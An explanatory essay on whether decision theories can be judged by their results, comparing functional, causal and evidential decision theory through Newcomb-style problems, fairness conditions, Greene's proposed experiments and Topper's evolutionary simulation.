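Yudkowsky and Soares turn to results partly because they think the usual case for two-boxing is circular. The argument that two-boxing dominates one-boxing holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is CDT's own way of evaluating acts. If one instead holds fixed the match between act and prediction, one-boxing does better. If one conditions on the act, as in EDT, refraining from smoking "dominates" in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance, and they prefer to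 compare how much utility each theory tends to achieve in practice. Their critics similarly object that one can count utility in several ways.

### Measures of success

Suppose followers of CDT, EDT and FDT face the transparent Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Followers of FDT find box B full 99% of the time, while followers of the other two find it full only 1% of the time.

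| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for an agent who sees two full boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff for an agent who sees box B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average for everyone who enters the problem | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Total for a life with ten such problems | $110,000 | $110,000 | $9,900,100 |
| Expected value by an accurate prior | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |

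FDT comes last in the first row, ties in the second and wins easily in the others. The lifetime total also depends on what else happens in that life. If the authorities fined every follower of FDT $20 million, a follower would need to meet at least 21 such predictors to come out ahead.

The last row matches the average only because the prior is accurate. Suppose the agent starts out believing that the predictor is 99% reliable, but he tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. By her prior, leaving the $1,000 behind is worth $990,010. It actually earns $500,500 on average, while taking everything earns $501,000.

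It also matters whose results go into the average. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying does nothing about termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse. If one house in ten is infested, then across all homeowners, those who would pay lose an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, and those who would refuse lose an average of $100,000. The average among people who get the letter is a bad guide here, and the average across all homeowners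 seems better.

Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on a population average, but he does not think this is the right test of a theory. He prefers to compare the theories over many different problems, ignoring how agents came to face them. By his test, seeing two full boxes is one problem and seeing an empty one is another, and it does not matter that CDT agents rarely face the first. CDT agents then get $1,000 more than FDT agents in the first problem and the same amount in the second. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

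Asking which theory a parent would want a daughter to follow does not settle the dispute. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that his answer would depend on what he knew. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, presumably because this would suggest she lacks the gene. If he knew that she lacked it, he would hope that she follows CDT. He would also hope for CDT if he knew what a long-dead predictor had put in her boxes and she did not. A parent who asks which theory it would be good news for her to follow is already using EDT's standard, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject for choosing acts.

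### Fair problems

Yudkowsky does not count every advantage as winning. He considers only losses that an agent could have expected, because someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has still made a bad bet. He also sets aside advantages that have nothing to do with the decision. In his chewing-gum version of the lesion problem, people without the harmful gene have fewer throat abscesses whether or not they chew gum, and this doesn't make them more rational.

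To exclude such cases, he asks that a problem be "decision-determined", meaning that one can describe how it produces its payoffs without mentioning anything about the agent except what she decides, or would decide, in a choice she faces in the problem. The description of Newcomb's problem includes her decision twice, when the predictor fills the box and when she chooses, but not how she reaches it. Nozick's original version, however, fails the test, because his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who he predicts will decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because of a coin toss therefore does worse than one who takes it after reflection.

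Past results are not enough to show that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who chose B were ill for a month. The outcome also depends on genes, although these results don't show it. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking B, but by chance none of them has tried it. The problem is therefore not decision-determined, and those who know they have the gene should choose B.

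Causal theorists can apply a stricter test, under which nothing may respond to a decision until the agent has acted on it. Yudkowsky calls the narrower class of problems that pass this test "action-determined", and Newcomb's problem is not one of them. He concedes that there is "a scent of justice" in holding people responsible only for what they have done.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they acknowledge that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. In their example, someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think she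 should be compared with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they do not know how to convert problems in this way in general.

Schwarz objects that the phrase "depends only on her behaviour" is ambiguous on the point in dispute. If it refers to evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if she acted differently, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz accepts that on one reading FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading "tailored to FDT". MacAskill adds that causal theorists already believe that two-boxing maximizes expected utility. Anyone who says that FDT gets more expected utility in the classic cases is therefore assuming a particular account of it, and which account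 is right is part of the dispute.

Critics can easily describe worlds in which FDT agents do badly. Schwarz imagines someone who offers them only bad options and gives followers of CDT excellent ones. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that one could invent such a world for any theory, and that this is why people call these problems unfair. The reply is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory is safe from punishment aimed at its followers. The claim about winning therefore needs a restriction. Timeless theorists exclude problems that reward a way of deciding, and causal theorists exclude problems that reward a decision before anyone has acted on it. Results cannot show which exclusion is correct, because each side's exclusion gives it the results it wants.

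### Greene's experiments

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Greene tries to make success a proper test of decision theories by treating decision theory as an experimental science. Pharmaceutical researchers vary the treatment, control for other influences and measure how patients do, and Greene wants decision theorists to do the same with thought experiments.

Greene takes the economist Thomas Schelling as his model. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name a side of a coin and win a prize if they agree. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, and if they pick at random they win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is rational, whatever its justification. Greene likewise wants to find out which rules succeed before looking for the principles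 behind them.

His method begins with the agent's beliefs. The theorist describes a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that false beliefs cannot affect the result, and works out how well different choices or choosers would do on average. The method does not specify what the experiment should vary. If the theorist varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both of Newcomb's boxes earns $1,000 more. If he varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn about $1 million. The same is true when the boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects the lesion, so smoking does better in both experiments. In a third kind of experiment, an evidential theorist can leave the prediction uncontrolled and record the average return of each act.

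Greene therefore thinks that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about what to vary. An agent can one-box in both versions and smoke in the lesion case by considering only ordinary causes, without a special account of expected utility. He favours varying the theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep a person from her goals, and he finds it odd to say that her rationality can too. He also requires that rewards not depend on which theory an agent follows, which is another version of the fairness condition.

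This makes the claim about winning much clearer, but an experiment cannot establish which factor it ought to vary. A hospital might find that its patients do best when doctors always follow a checklist. But when a doctor can see that the checklist is wrong for her patient, the hospital's figures do not obviously settle what she should do.

In the twin dilemma, the result also depends on whose theory the experimenter changes. If he changes only one prisoner's theory, that prisoner earns $1,000 more with a theory that recommends defecting than with one that recommends cooperating. If he changes both, each prisoner earns $999,000 more with a theory that recommends cooperating. Neither prisoner's theory affects the other's, which favours changing only one. But then the two may no longer reason alike, and the agent's belief that they do would be false.

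### Whether results can show what an agent is

A follower of FDT thinks of herself as an algorithm that both prisoners run, so she treats her choice as determining what both of them do. A contributor to LessWrong has argued that better results cannot support this way of thinking. They invent a "genetic decision theory", in which an agent is her genetic material. Identical twins then count as one agent, so they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and end up richer than two followers of CDT. Nobody would take this as evidence that people are their genes. The contributor concludes that one should settle what an agent is before comparing decision theories, because otherwise the theories address different problems.

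One reader answered that results do count against the genetic view. Identical twins sometimes choose differently, and a follower of the view would cooperate with a twin who defects, expecting $1,000,000 and getting nothing. The contributor agreed that the view is bad, but said that its fault is making false predictions, and that people should argue about that.

That seems right, and it makes results harder to use against CDT. A CDT agent who knows that her twin reasons as she does can correctly predict that both will defect and that she will get $1,000. If she makes a mistake, it is in how she compares her options.

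### Topper's simulation

Another reader proposed placing followers of each theory in a simulated world of predictors, stranded hitchhikers and suspicious police officers to see who wins. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ran an early test of this kind with three games. Agents who earned more were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% changed type at random. Topper left out EDT, which he considered unpopular and flawed.

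The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated got 7 each, and two who defected got 4 each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 1. A population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and "Cooperators", who always cooperated. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. CDT agents ignored it and defected. FDT agents cooperated if the signal indicated another FDT agent, and otherwise defected. In the first generation, the expected scores were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for Cooperators. FDT agents later took over the population.

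FDT agents needed to recognize one another for this to work. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, FDT agents began to win. They also won when CDT agents started with a large majority, but only because random changes of type kept adding FDT agents. Without those changes, CDT agents stayed at about 90% of the population.

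The second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent could expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, while a CDT agent could expect 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. As a result, FDT agents quickly took over. Topper then chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs.

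In the third game, everyone picked a number from 0 to 100 and tried to guess two-thirds of the average. A third of the players guessed at random. In the first round, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. However, Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when predicting the average, and he admits this made their behaviour "rather shallow". One guess barely moves the average in a population of thousands, so if CDT agents had predicted one another correctly, they and the FDT agents would all have guessed about 20, and FDT would have had almost no advantage.

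Topper argues that people can partly read one another's intentions, as poker players do, and that AI systems might read one another's code. If so, an agent may benefit from being the kind that cooperates with agents like itself. But causal theorists already accept that such a character can be worth having. A CDT agent could believe every result of the simulation and still think she should take both boxes when she sees them full.

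Reproductive success is also an unreliable sign of rationality. If someone simulated the smoking lesion problem in this way, people without the lesion would not smoke, would live longer and would come to dominate. Yudkowsky would call the problem unfair, because the lesion determined who survived, rather than conclude that smoking is irrational. Topper's results therefore support FDT as a theory of rational acts only if one already accepts the timeless theorists' view of fairness.

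### Changing what an agent wants

Schwarz asks why natural selection would not have favoured people who refuse blackmail and cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, since similar situations have probably been common in human history. He answers that natural selection could have given people pride or concern for others without changing how they make decisions. He would have an engineer build the same desires into a CDT agent.

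Suppose that a CDT agent in Topper's first game values each unit her opponent gets at w units of her own. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 7 + 7w to her and defecting is worth 10 + w. If the opponent defects, the values are 1 + 10w and 4 + 4w. In both cases, she should cooperate if w is more than one half. If she cared this much about everyone, defectors would exploit her as they exploit the Cooperators. If she cared this much only about opponents whose signal matched her own type, agents like her could replace the FDT agents in the simulation and make the same choices. They would earn as much and spread as fast, so the simulation could not show which theory was better.

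Giving a CDT agent pride reproduces FDT's results less exactly. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. A CDT agent will refuse to pay if she values defying him at more than $99,000, and a blackmailer who can see this will leave her alone. But another criminal may threaten everyone he meets without predicting how they will respond. An FDT agent pays him because her refusal would not have prevented the threat, whereas the proud agent refuses and is ruined. The engineer could make the CDT agent proud only towards blackmailers who choose their victims by prediction, but her desires would then have to depend on much the same facts as FDT's recommendations do.

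Schwarz even concedes that purely selfish people might do better over their lives if they followed FDT. He still thinks such a person would be wrong to accept ruin when she could avoid it by paying a dollar.
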